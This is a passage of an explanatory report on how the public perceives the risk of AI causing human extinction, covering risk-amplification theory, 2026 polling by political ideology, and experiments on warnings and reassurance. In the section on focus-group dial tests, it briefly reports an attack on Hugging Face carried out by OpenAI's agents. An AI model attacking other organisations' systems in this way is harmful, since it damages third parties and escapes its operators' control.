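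Reassurance from companies has a similar weakness. Kasperson and colleagues warn that when officials call a risk very low compared with others, people may conclude that the officials don't care who gets hurt. They also quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's view that it is harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. In September 2026, however, the leaders of several AI companies offered little reassurance. Most of it came from President Trump, who went on to call fears of extinction a hoax. According to SmarterArticles, only about half of the people in the Politico poll said the AI leaders believed their own warnings.

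Predictions that don't come true may lower alarm too, but how much they should depends on what the forecaster predicted. Suppose Dana thinks two forecasts are equally believable. One gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and the other gives 0.1%. Ten years later, everyone is still alive. Her confidence in the first forecast should now be:

0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47%

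Her confidence in the first forecaster has fallen by only 3 points, because both forecasters thought survival much more likely than extinction. If the first had given extinction a 90% chance, her confidence should have fallen from 50% to about 9%. A quiet decade could therefore leave Hubinger's estimate almost unchanged.

People may not reason this way, especially if they remember a warning without its probability. Coxon gave the BBC a timeline of two years in the worst case, and of six months to a year in one scenario involving swarms of AI agents. If people misremember the worst case as a forecast, he may seem to have been wrong once the date has passed.

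### Chatbots as a source

People can also ask a chatbot how likely AI is to kill everyone. The 241 language models that Kauk questioned gave a median answer of 10%. He suspects that they repeat published estimates, and the fact that 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources supports this.

If he is right, a chatbot would affect users differently from a frightening headline. Its figure of about 10% could lower the estimates of alarmed people and raise those of sceptics. Moussaïd and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved 30% to 50% of the way towards someone else's judgement. If Dana and a colleague each moved 40% of the way towards the chatbot's 10%, her estimate would fall from 30% to 22% and her colleague's would rise from 1% to 4.6%. Both would be closer to the published average without learning anything new about the danger.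 Later polls might then seem to show that the public and the experts had reached the same conclusion independently.

This is speculative, since Kauk studied models, not their users. He also required every model to give a probability, while someone who asks whether AI will kill us may get a list of arguments without a number. The answer can depend on which model people use and when they ask. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheapest end of the price range to 13.2% at the most expensive. Almost half of the variation in single answers came from differences between repeated runs of the same model at the same setting. But models released after early March 2026 agreed more closely with each other than older ones did, so users may increasingly get similar figures.

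### Does amplification assume a true level of risk?

A common objection to the social amplification of risk framework is that a researcher seems to need to know how large a risk really was before claiming that the media amplified it. Kasperson and colleagues reject this, saying there is no "true" risk that society then distorts. Yet they begin by asking why risks that experts consider minor cause so much concern, which makes the experts' assessment look like the correct baseline.

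The best argument for taking public alarm seriously is that experts often leave out some kinds of harm. For example, an assessment of Three Mile Island based only on deaths would miss the damage to the nuclear industry. Public alarm can therefore correct an estimate that is too narrow, but it can also exaggerate a danger.

This answer doesn't help much with AI extinction, because experts disagree about the number of deaths. If the true chance of extinction is 0.01%, the September coverage probably made the danger seem too large, and if it is 50%, even that coverage may have made it seem too small. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the word in a narrower sense and comparing a message with its source, as in the triclosan experiment, without deciding whether the source was right.

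Critics also object that the framework explains events only after they happen. If an accident frightens people, someone must have amplified it, and if it doesn't, someone must have attenuated it, so no outcome could prove the framework wrong. Kasperson and colleagues partly concede this, calling their framework "fledgling" rather than a finished theory and leaving open whether it will ever predict public reactions to a new risk.

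Later research offers some support for the framework. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, found that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks and events. But it is easier to find patterns in past events than to predict the next reaction. To test the framework on AI, researchers could ask a panel to rate each newly disclosed incident or resignation for signal value on the day it becomes public, before anyone knows how much coverage it will get. If the ratings failed to predict which events alarmed the public a month later, that would be evidence against the framework.

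## Why have liberals become more worried while conservatives have not?

In 2023, YouGov found that American liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI might end humanity, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. In a poll for the Economist on 18–21 September, YouGov also found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, although that question covers every kind of risk, not only extinction.

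The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives is unlikely to be due to chance. If YouGov interviewed about 1,100 people, as it did in June 2025, the gap is more than three standard errors, even after allowing for weighting.

### How one group can move the national figure

Suppose again that liberals are a quarter of American adults and conservatives three-eighths. Their contributions to the change in national concern between 2023 and 2026 are then:

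- liberals: 0.25 × 19 = +4.75 points
- conservatives: 0.375 × (−1) ≈ −0.4 points

If liberals were the only group whose answers changed, national concern rose by about 4.4 points. Moderates and people with no stated ideology may have become more worried too, but their concern would have had to rise by about 13 points or more for them to contribute more than liberals to the national increase.

Conservatives were about as concerned in 2026 as in 2023, but their concern probably fell and recovered in between. National concern had dropped to 36% by December 2024. If conservatives had stayed at 44%, everyone else must have averaged about 31% that month, which is less likely than conservatives' concern falling along with everyone else's. If so, both conservatives and liberals have become more worried since 2024, and the question is why liberals' concern rose so much more.

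### When the gap appeared

Surveys from 2023 found little sign of a partisan divide. That July, the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of Democratic and 78% of Republican voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In the Clearer Thinking survey of October 2025, overall concern still did not differ notably by politics, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

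The table adds three polls from 2026. YouGov asked in February and March about "a technology" ending the human race. Annenberg broke down both waves of its panel by party. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September.

| Date | Answer | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42% | 45% |
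| February–March 2026 | Concerned about a technology ending the human race (YouGov) | 46% | 37% |
| June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 41% | 36% |
| June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% |
| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% |
| September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% |
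| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |

The gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction therefore probably opened before the warnings of September 2026, though it may have been smaller then. YouGov could show more precisely when the gap opened by publishing the results of its polls from late 2024 and 2025 by ideology.

Liberals and conservatives still agree on a good deal about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll from October in which people across parties worried about AI. In that poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control. People can easily agree that AI needs supervision even if they disagree about whether it could kill everyone.

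### Five possible causes

Several explanations fit the basic pattern, but they make different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Party cues | The gap widens after politicians take sides, especially among people who follow politics |
| Attitudes to the sitting government | The side out of power worries more, and the gap reverses when the presidency changes hands |
| Distrust of technology companies | People who distrust the companies are more afraid, and liberals' distrust has grown faster |
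| Different news sources | Audiences of different outlets disagree even when they support the same party |
| Group values | People who value equality worry more than people who value free enterprise, whoever governs |

#### Party cues

A party cue is a sign of where one's political side stands, which people use as a shortcut to an opinion. A voter with no time to read about AI safety can still hear that the president calls the fear a hoax, and agree or disagree depending on what she thinks of him.

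President Trump gave a clear cue in posts on 14 September 2026, when he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking panic, and grouped fear of AI with climate change and his own impeachments (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). These posts can't have created the partisan gap, because six months earlier Democrats were already 9 points more likely than Republicans to worry about a technology ending the human race. But Basu notes that Trump had favoured faster AI development from the start, so his earlier statements may have contributed to it.

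Many Republicans had not adopted his position. In the *Trump and AI* poll, taken one or two days after the posts, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. His position had had little time to spread, so a later poll might look different. Still, Republicans had also moved against him earlier in the year on data centres, whose construction he champions. Between the two waves of the Annenberg panel, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans, slightly more than among Democrats (57% to 69%).

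Cues from Democratic politicians are an even weaker explanation for the rise in worry among liberals. In *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Rothschild (2026) described Democrats as stressing the urgency of AI without agreeing on what to do about it. Voters did not clearly favor either party on the issue. In April, 51% told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans. In the September poll that Rothschild covered, Republicans led 42% to 40%.

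Liberals may instead have become more worried in reaction to reassurance from Trump, whom they distrust. Conservatives' overall concern may have barely changed because the summer's incidents raised it while Trump's dismissals lowered it by about as much.

#### The sitting government

Attitudes to the government fit the timing of this change better. Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, but liberals were much more worried in 2026, under Trump. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats at least somewhat trusted the US government to use technology responsibly.

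This could be a reasonable response rather than a bias. A liberal who believes that regulation can prevent an AI catastrophe has a reason to raise her estimate of the danger when a president who opposes regulation takes office. The large partisan gap in the Annenberg question about regulation may arise in the same way, because people who say "the government has done too little" are partly judging whoever is in charge.

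If people worry less when their own side is in power, conservatives should have become calmer, but their concern in 2026 was only 1 point below its 2023 level. The incidents may have offset a larger fall here too. With only one reading under each president, we can't separate the effect of the presidency from the effects of everything else that changed, including the AI systems themselves.

#### Companies and news

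Distrust of technology companies is too common to explain much of the gap by itself. In September, 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust also has no clear effect on fear, because a person who distrusts the companies may think they will build something deadly, or may dismiss their warnings as advertising.

News sources differ more visibly. When Trump dismissed the warnings, *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall, stressed American leadership and free-market progress, while Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) presented him as playing down a danger. Readers of the two sites could form very different ideas of whether there was anything to fear.

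Democrats also hear slightly more about AI. In the summer wave of the Annenberg panel, 81% had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 72% of Republicans. However, people choose outlets that suit their politics, so a difference in worry between audiences wouldn't prove that the coverage caused it. To test that, researchers would need to follow people who changed their news habits, or pay some people to change them.

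#### Values shared within a group

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues argue that people judge dangers in ways that fit the values of the groups they belong to. They call this cultural cognition and place people on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. People who favour hierarchy and individual enterprise tend to doubt environmental dangers, because accepting them would justify restrictions on industry. Holding the group's view is also easier for most people, because one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends if it is unpopular.

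Applied simply to AI, the theory predicts that conservatives should have been less worried from the beginning, but in 2023 they weren't. A 2009 experiment by Kahan and colleagues may explain why. It was about nanotechnology, which few Americans then knew much about. People with different values gave similar answers when they had no information, but disagreed after reading balanced information about risks and benefits. Something similar may have happened with AI as people learned more about it. But this explanation makes the theory hard to disprove, because the theory then allows for both agreement and disagreement.

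The psychologist Sander van der Linden argues that the theory is partly circular, because its value scales measure political opinions much like the ones they are supposed to explain. Lennart Sjöberg objects that the scales explain only a small part of the differences in perceived risk. His objection also applies to the gap on AI, since in a poll with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, ideology would explain only about 3% of the variance in concern (0.085² ÷ (0.525 × 0.475)), a third of what age explained in 2023.

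Group values seem to help explain which harms people worry about. In YouGov's survey on technology, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about economic inequality and discrimination (70% to 44% on both), while Republicans were more concerned about moral values (75% to 63%). Group values seem to explain worry about extinction less well, because extinction would destroy what both groups care about.

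Attitudes to the sitting government seem the most plausible main cause, with party cues helping to widen the gap. The evidence for this is mostly that the timing fits, and it would be much weaker if it turned out that liberals became more worried before Trump returned to office.

### Warnings that persuaded only one side

In summer 2026, the research firm Engagious tested how liberals and conservatives respond to the same warning. It held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, and used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show how they react as a message plays. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) names no client, but it calls the script for regulation "pro-safety" and the rival script the "opposition", so whoever commissioned the work probably wanted to build support for regulation.

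In July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which most participants had not heard of. The firm reports that this had a sizable persuasive effect and that participants stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible.

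If that is right, conservatives were doubting the messengers more than the danger. But the tests are weak evidence of this, because Engagious gives no figures and changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as by adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to hear either the executives' warnings or the account of the attack.

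The July groups also supported the firm's six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch". Conservatives were more receptive to measures like these than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the US set for itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

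Some Republicans may believe that AI might destroy humanity but still oppose slowing it down because they think China would build the same system anyway. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters in the September Politico poll were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries.

### Will AI divide Americans as climate change did?

In the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about whether global warming had begun. Their answers moved far apart over the next decade as politicians took opposing sides. Fear of extinction from AI also started out bipartisan, and Trump now calls both dangers hoaxes.

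So far the partisan division over AI is much smaller than the one over climate. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, Democrats were 36 points more likely than Republicans to be concerned about technology's effect on the environment (75% to 39%), but only 9 points more likely to worry about technology ending the human race. Climate policy also threatened an industry that many Republican politicians defended. Few oil executives asked the government to slow them down, but several heads of AI companies have, and most Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The comparison would be stronger if Republican politicians united behind Trump's position and their voters stopped supporting safety rules.

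It is unclear whether other countries have a similar split, because there are no comparable repeated polls by party. Britain would be a useful test. Labour has governed there since 2024, so if people fear AI more when the other side is in power, worry should have grown more among voters on the right than on the left. If group values explain the split, it should have grown more on the left. YouGov has asked Britons whether AI ending all human life is realistic. Repeating the question and comparing the answers of each party's voters over time could help to settle which explanation is right.

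## Do warnings and reassurances change people's minds?

Polls suggest that fear of extinction rose in 2026, but they can't show that warnings caused the rise. A randomised experiment can test whether a warning changes people's answers. The researcher randomly assigns people to read the warning, something else or nothing, then asks everyone the same questions. In a before-and-after study, everyone answers the questions, reads the warning and answers again. This is cheaper, but people may change their answers to please the researcher, and without a control group the researcher can't tell whether they did.

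Some message tests measure how people react to a message, not whether it changes their minds. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI they found most and least compelling, and Engagious recorded how people reacted while a message played. People may find a message unappealing and still become more afraid.

### Headlines about extinction

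Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest experiments on this question. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods for all three experiments.

Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with the opening lines of the articles. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same for all three topics.

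The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one participant in four moving up a point and nobody else moving. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was only 0.31 and was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% level three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

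For the capability question, participants judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. A reader could come to believe that AI is capable of killing everyone but still doubt that it ever will. The later experiments also measured likelihood and impact separately, but the clearest result is for capability. That result is good evidence that headlines make extinction seem more possible, but weaker evidence that they make people expect it.

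### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object that warnings about extinction might distract from current problems. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, told Scientific American that vague scenarios act as a "smokescreen" for "mundane but much more urgent issues". Other critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, presumably because it draws attention away from problems with products they already sell, such as biased hiring tools.

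The argument assumes that attention is limited, so giving extinction more attention leaves less for bias or misinformation. If readers' attention works this way, the extinction headlines should have lowered their ratings of present harms. The table shows the changes Hoes and Gilardi found.

| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
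| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. The one decrease narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051) and disappeared in the larger third experiment. The only change that remained significant was the rise of 0.18, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce. Perhaps bad news of any kind about AI makes people think worse of it, as the affect heuristic would predict. Participants rated present harms above extinction on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had seen.

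This is strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people dismiss bias. The evidence is limited, though, because participants could give every harm the top rating, whereas ranking the harms would force them to choose. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two experiments, but their article focuses on the ratings.

Editors and legislators have to choose between these subjects, because a newspaper has one front page and a committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend it on hiring software. Every group that saw headlines in these experiments saw five, so the experiments couldn't test whether stories about extinction displace stories about present harms. To find out, someone would have to count news stories, hearings and bills on each subject before and after an episode like the one in September 2026.

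In the University of Zurich release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was suitably careful when she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Gilardi went a little further, saying that people were much more worried about present risks. Participants had rated those risks as more likely, which isn't the same as worrying more about them.

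### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a much longer message than five headlines, the March 2026 Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument with Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had gathered beforehand. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because learning from human writing may help them understand human values.

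Before and after the event, attendees picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Using the midpoint of each range, Kestin and Soares calculated that the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people whose two answers they could match. Of these, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The table leaves out one attendee who had heard nothing about the subject before.

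| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Most people who came to this talk were already alarmed, and their willingness to spend an evening on the subject may have made them easier to persuade. The result can't be applied to people who would never have come.

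People who left early may also have been less convinced, so missing answers could have exaggerated the effect, but they probably didn't create it. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those did not answer the second. If those 40 didn't change their minds, the average rise among all 129 was about 4.4 points (6.4 × 89 ÷ 129). The 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise completely, which seems unlikely.

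If people had answered carelessly, roughly as many would have moved down as up, so carelessness can't explain why 29 moved up and only 6 moved down. Pressure to agree is harder to rule out. The survey was anonymous, but everyone in the room knew which answer the speaker would like, so politeness could explain some of the shift. Surveying a second audience that heard an equally committed sceptic would have helped to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the speaker. Soares was also testing the effect of a talk he gave on his own book, and his co-author moderated the discussion. They were not neutral about the event, though their identical multiple-choice surveys left little room for bias in the scoring.

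The pattern by familiarity is also less certain than it looks in the table. Attendees rated their familiarity only after the event, so some who found the talk persuasive may have decided in hindsight that they had known little. The expert group also had only ten people. If each had the same 22% chance of moving up as people with a great deal of familiarity, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them would have moved up (0.78¹⁰).

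### Articles, videos and essays

Other studies tested materials that people might come across online. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023) summarises a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks. The Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a follow-up. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a small pilot study in 2025. Hou and colleagues included a packet of alarming articles in their experiment on human-like language. The oldest study, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), used the blog's own readers as participants.

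| Study | Participants and message | Comparison | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | 500 Americans and Dutch people; one news article or video each | Before and after | Mean estimate of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | Same session |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 350 Americans; one of seven articles or videos | Before and after | Mean estimate rose by about 4 to 11 points, concern by 0.7 to 1.5 on a 0–10 scale | Same session |
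| Wilson | 100 Americans; one of four short texts | None | 79% said they had become more concerned | Same session |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans; excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks | Before and after | More negative about AI's effect on society; less confidence in safety testing | Same session |
| Slate Star Codex | About 3,000 readers; one of four essays on AI risk | Essay on another subject | Concern rose by about 0.5 on a 1–10 scale | Same session, and one month |

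All five studies found more alarm after the message, but some of the measures would show a change even if nobody's beliefs had changed. Wilson did not measure people's concern before they read the text, and instead asked them afterward how it had affected their concern, which invites them to report an effect. The Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name likely causes of extinction, then asked again after they read an article about AI causing extinction. People who added AI the second time may just have been reminded of it. The researchers also counted each person as either more aware or not affected, so people who moved AI down the list did not offset those who moved it up.

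The change in the estimated probability is more informative, since a reminder of AI alone gives people no reason to answer 20% rather than 13%. Still, participants had seen the question minutes earlier and could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Peter Wildeford, commenting on Otto's summary, also objected that people on Prolific, where the study found its participants, are unusually liberal and educated. This may have mattered little for fear of extinction in 2022 and 2023, when that fear barely differed by politics, but it would matter more now.

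The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time had some trust in that outlet, compared with about 58% for Fox News, and the Fox items raised awareness least. But the Fox video raised estimates of the chance of extinction about as much as the Economist item did. Only about 50 people saw each, and the items made different arguments. Showing people the same article under different outlets' names would separate the effect of trust in the outlet from the effect of the article's quality.

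Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their results on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had changed than if it hadn't. Their results on safety testing were 37 times more likely. On losing control of AI, the subject closest to extinction, the evidence was inconclusive. They asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so some of the loss of confidence in testing may come from the change in questions.

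The Slate Star Codex experiment had the best design of the five. Its author used the last digit of readers' birth dates, which is close to random, to assign them one of four essays on AI or an unrelated essay about whether we live in a simulation. Only half the participants rated their concern beforehand, because he worried that people who remembered their first answer would adjust their second to please him. Those who had rated it beforehand changed no differently from those who hadn't. All four AI essays produced more concern than the unrelated one, with no significant differences between the four.

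Readers who knew little about the debate became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 points for readers overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This only weakly supports the Harvard finding that newcomers change their views most. The experiment also couldn't test true newcomers, because almost everyone who read the blog had already heard of the debate.

### Do the effects last?

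Of these studies, only the one by Slate Star Codex surveyed its readers again, a month later. About two-thirds of the effect remained, and readers of each AI essay were still more concerned than those who had read the unrelated one. One commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the second, so about 35% had dropped out. If readers who found AI risk silly were less likely to come back, the lasting effect would look larger than it was.

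Another commenter thought that readers might have agreed with the essays to be polite to a writer they liked. The author replied that in a year people might have forgotten which essay they had read, which would remove that pressure. Other readers doubted that people would forget.

Changes of mind can last longer on other subjects. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A headline can't answer a reader's own objections, so its effect may fade sooner. The kind of evidence available may also matter, because many claims in a conspiracy theory can be checked against records of what happened, while no records could settle whether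 AI will kill everyone.

Longer arguments don't always change people's minds either. In Karger and colleagues' forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's estimates in four months. They had probably heard most of the arguments before, which could also explain why Harvard's self-described experts hardly changed their views.

### Reassurance and disagreement

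Researchers have tested reassurance much less than warning. All the studies in the table gave people reasons to worry about AI. None gave a randomly chosen group arguments that extinction is unlikely and then measured whether their fear fell.

Some experiments come close to testing reassurance by describing AI's benefits. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some participants in an American survey read a sentence about AI making people safer and solving the world's problems, while others read that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither. The warning lowered support by slightly more than the promise raised it, but all these differences are small. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi also showed one group headlines about AI's benefits,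 but their article concentrates on the effects of the extinction headlines.

A person can believe that AI will cure cancer and also that it may later escape human control, so a promise of benefits doesn't give her a reason to think AI is safe. To reassure her about extinction, a message would have to answer the argument that AI could cause it, for example by explaining why a machine might have no drive to preserve itself.

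The closest thing to a test of that kind is a June 2023 Munk Debate in Canada, where Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark at the start. According to Global Nerdy, the sceptics had gained 4% of the vote by the end, so they won under the debate's rules.

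The Harvard audience moved towards alarm and the Munk audience moved slightly away from it. One explanation is that Soares faced a moderator who raised objections, while Bengio and Tegmark faced two prominent scientists who believed their own objections. If that is right, warnings may lose much of their effect when a credible expert disagrees in the same discussion. But the audiences, speakers and questions all differed, and a shift of 4% could come from a few people who voted only once. The Munk debate also doesn't separate the effect of LeCun's and Mitchell's arguments from the effect of seeing experts disagree, which Kasperson and colleagues expected to increase concern about a hazard people already fear.

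Deliberation is another way to expose people to both sides. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an event in October 2025 at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions affecting consumers. The organisers compared the results with control groups, which neither the Harvard event nor the Munk debate had. The results don't directly show how deliberation affects fear of extinction, but the same method would work for that topic.

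A study directly comparing warnings with reassurances would also need many participants. Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups in the share who are concerned takes about 1,570 people per group. If 35% dropped out before a second survey, as in the 2016 experiment, each group would have to start with about 2,400. A study with four groups (a warning, a reassurance, both, and an unrelated article) would need about 9,700 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

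### From a single session to national opinion

Even a real effect on readers may be too small to show up in a national poll, because most people never see any one message. Suppose that an article raises readers' estimates of extinction by 6.8 points, the average in Otto's study, that one adult in five reads it, and that two-thirds of the effect remains after a month. The national average would then rise by:

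6.8 × 0.2 × 0.67 ≈ 0.9 points

An ordinary poll would miss a change that small. In real life, people can also stop reading, and those who finish an article about extinction may already agree with it.

In studies by the Existential Risk Observatory, 6.9% of participants named AI as a likely cause of extinction in December 2022, and 12.3% did in April 2023, before they were shown anything. ChatGPT became popular and the pause letter appeared between the two studies, yet the share rose by only about 5 points. In the April study, a single article or video led between 30% and 52% of participants to name AI for the first time or rank it higher. The comparison is rough, because only the December sample included Dutch participants. Still, it suggests that much of the effect researchers measure minutes after people see a message doesn't carry over to the public, either because it fades or because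 most people never see the message.

Experiments could also underestimate the effect of warnings. Nobody in these studies heard the same warning every day for a week or discussed it with a trusted colleague. The control groups had also been exposed to the real news, so the experiments measure only the effect of one more message. Most of them took place before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have made later warnings easier to believe.

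An average effect also can't explain why concern grew so much more among liberals than among conservatives. Warnings could explain that gap only if they affected the two groups differently or reached one of them more often. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology and made their data public, so other researchers could check whether liberals and conservatives responded differently to the extinction headlines in 2024. If they responded alike, the later gap probably came from something that happened afterwards, such as the change of president or the different news each side heard.

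## How should researchers speak to the public about the risk?

Researchers disagree about how to speak to the public about AI extinction partly because they have different aims. Some want listeners to understand the argument, some want them to accept it, and some want them to act on it. A talk can inform people without persuading them, as when they leave better able to explain the argument but less afraid. It can also persuade them without moving them to act, as when they leave frightened and then do nothing. Evidence can show which message serves each aim, but not which aim a researcher ought to have.

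### The case for stating alarm plainly

Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, argues that people who fear extinction should say so rather than talk about respectable-sounding risks like job losses or bioterrorism. He says listeners notice when a speaker is holding something back. In his experience, elected officials respond better to frank talk about superintelligence than to talk about deepfakes. He adds that measures against deepfakes wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to introduce the subject gradually.

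Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he discusses SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. Someone who helped draft it concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, but Soares thinks the bill was already too mild. Politicians who opposed regulation talked about competition with China and about protecting established companies, which suggested to him that they hadn't understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction. He argues that someone who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for annual reports. He concedes that each side could fit the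 evidence to its existing view.

His other evidence comes from requests for endorsements of his book. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most of the elected officials and most of the people working in AI they asked declined to comment, and people who agree to read such a book are not representative of the public. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% at the Harvard talk, but that audience had also chosen to come.

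The argument from honesty doesn't depend on any of this evidence. If a researcher believes that her field may kill everyone, people who hear only about her lesser worries will misunderstand what she thinks. The same argument applies to a researcher who puts the chance at 0.1%, and it doesn't justify exaggeration by either of them.

### The case for restraint

Some critics accept that researchers should warn the public but object to putting a number on the risk. After Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people would take this for an expert estimate based on evidence. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, so Gold thinks researchers should explain how things could go wrong without giving a percentage.

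The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small ones. For AI extinction, there are no past cases and no reliable theory to base an estimate on. A good forecasting record can't show whom to believe either. A forecaster who never gives any event less than a 1% chance would score almost as well as one who correctly gives some events a chance of one in a million, so a habit of overestimating rare disasters could go unnoticed.

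Their argument is about using these numbers to justify public policy, and it is strong there because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. It is weaker as advice to a researcher explaining her own view. If she says only that the risk is "serious", neither listeners nor colleagues who want to disagree with her can tell whether she means 1% or 60%. They learn more from a number she clearly labels as a guess.

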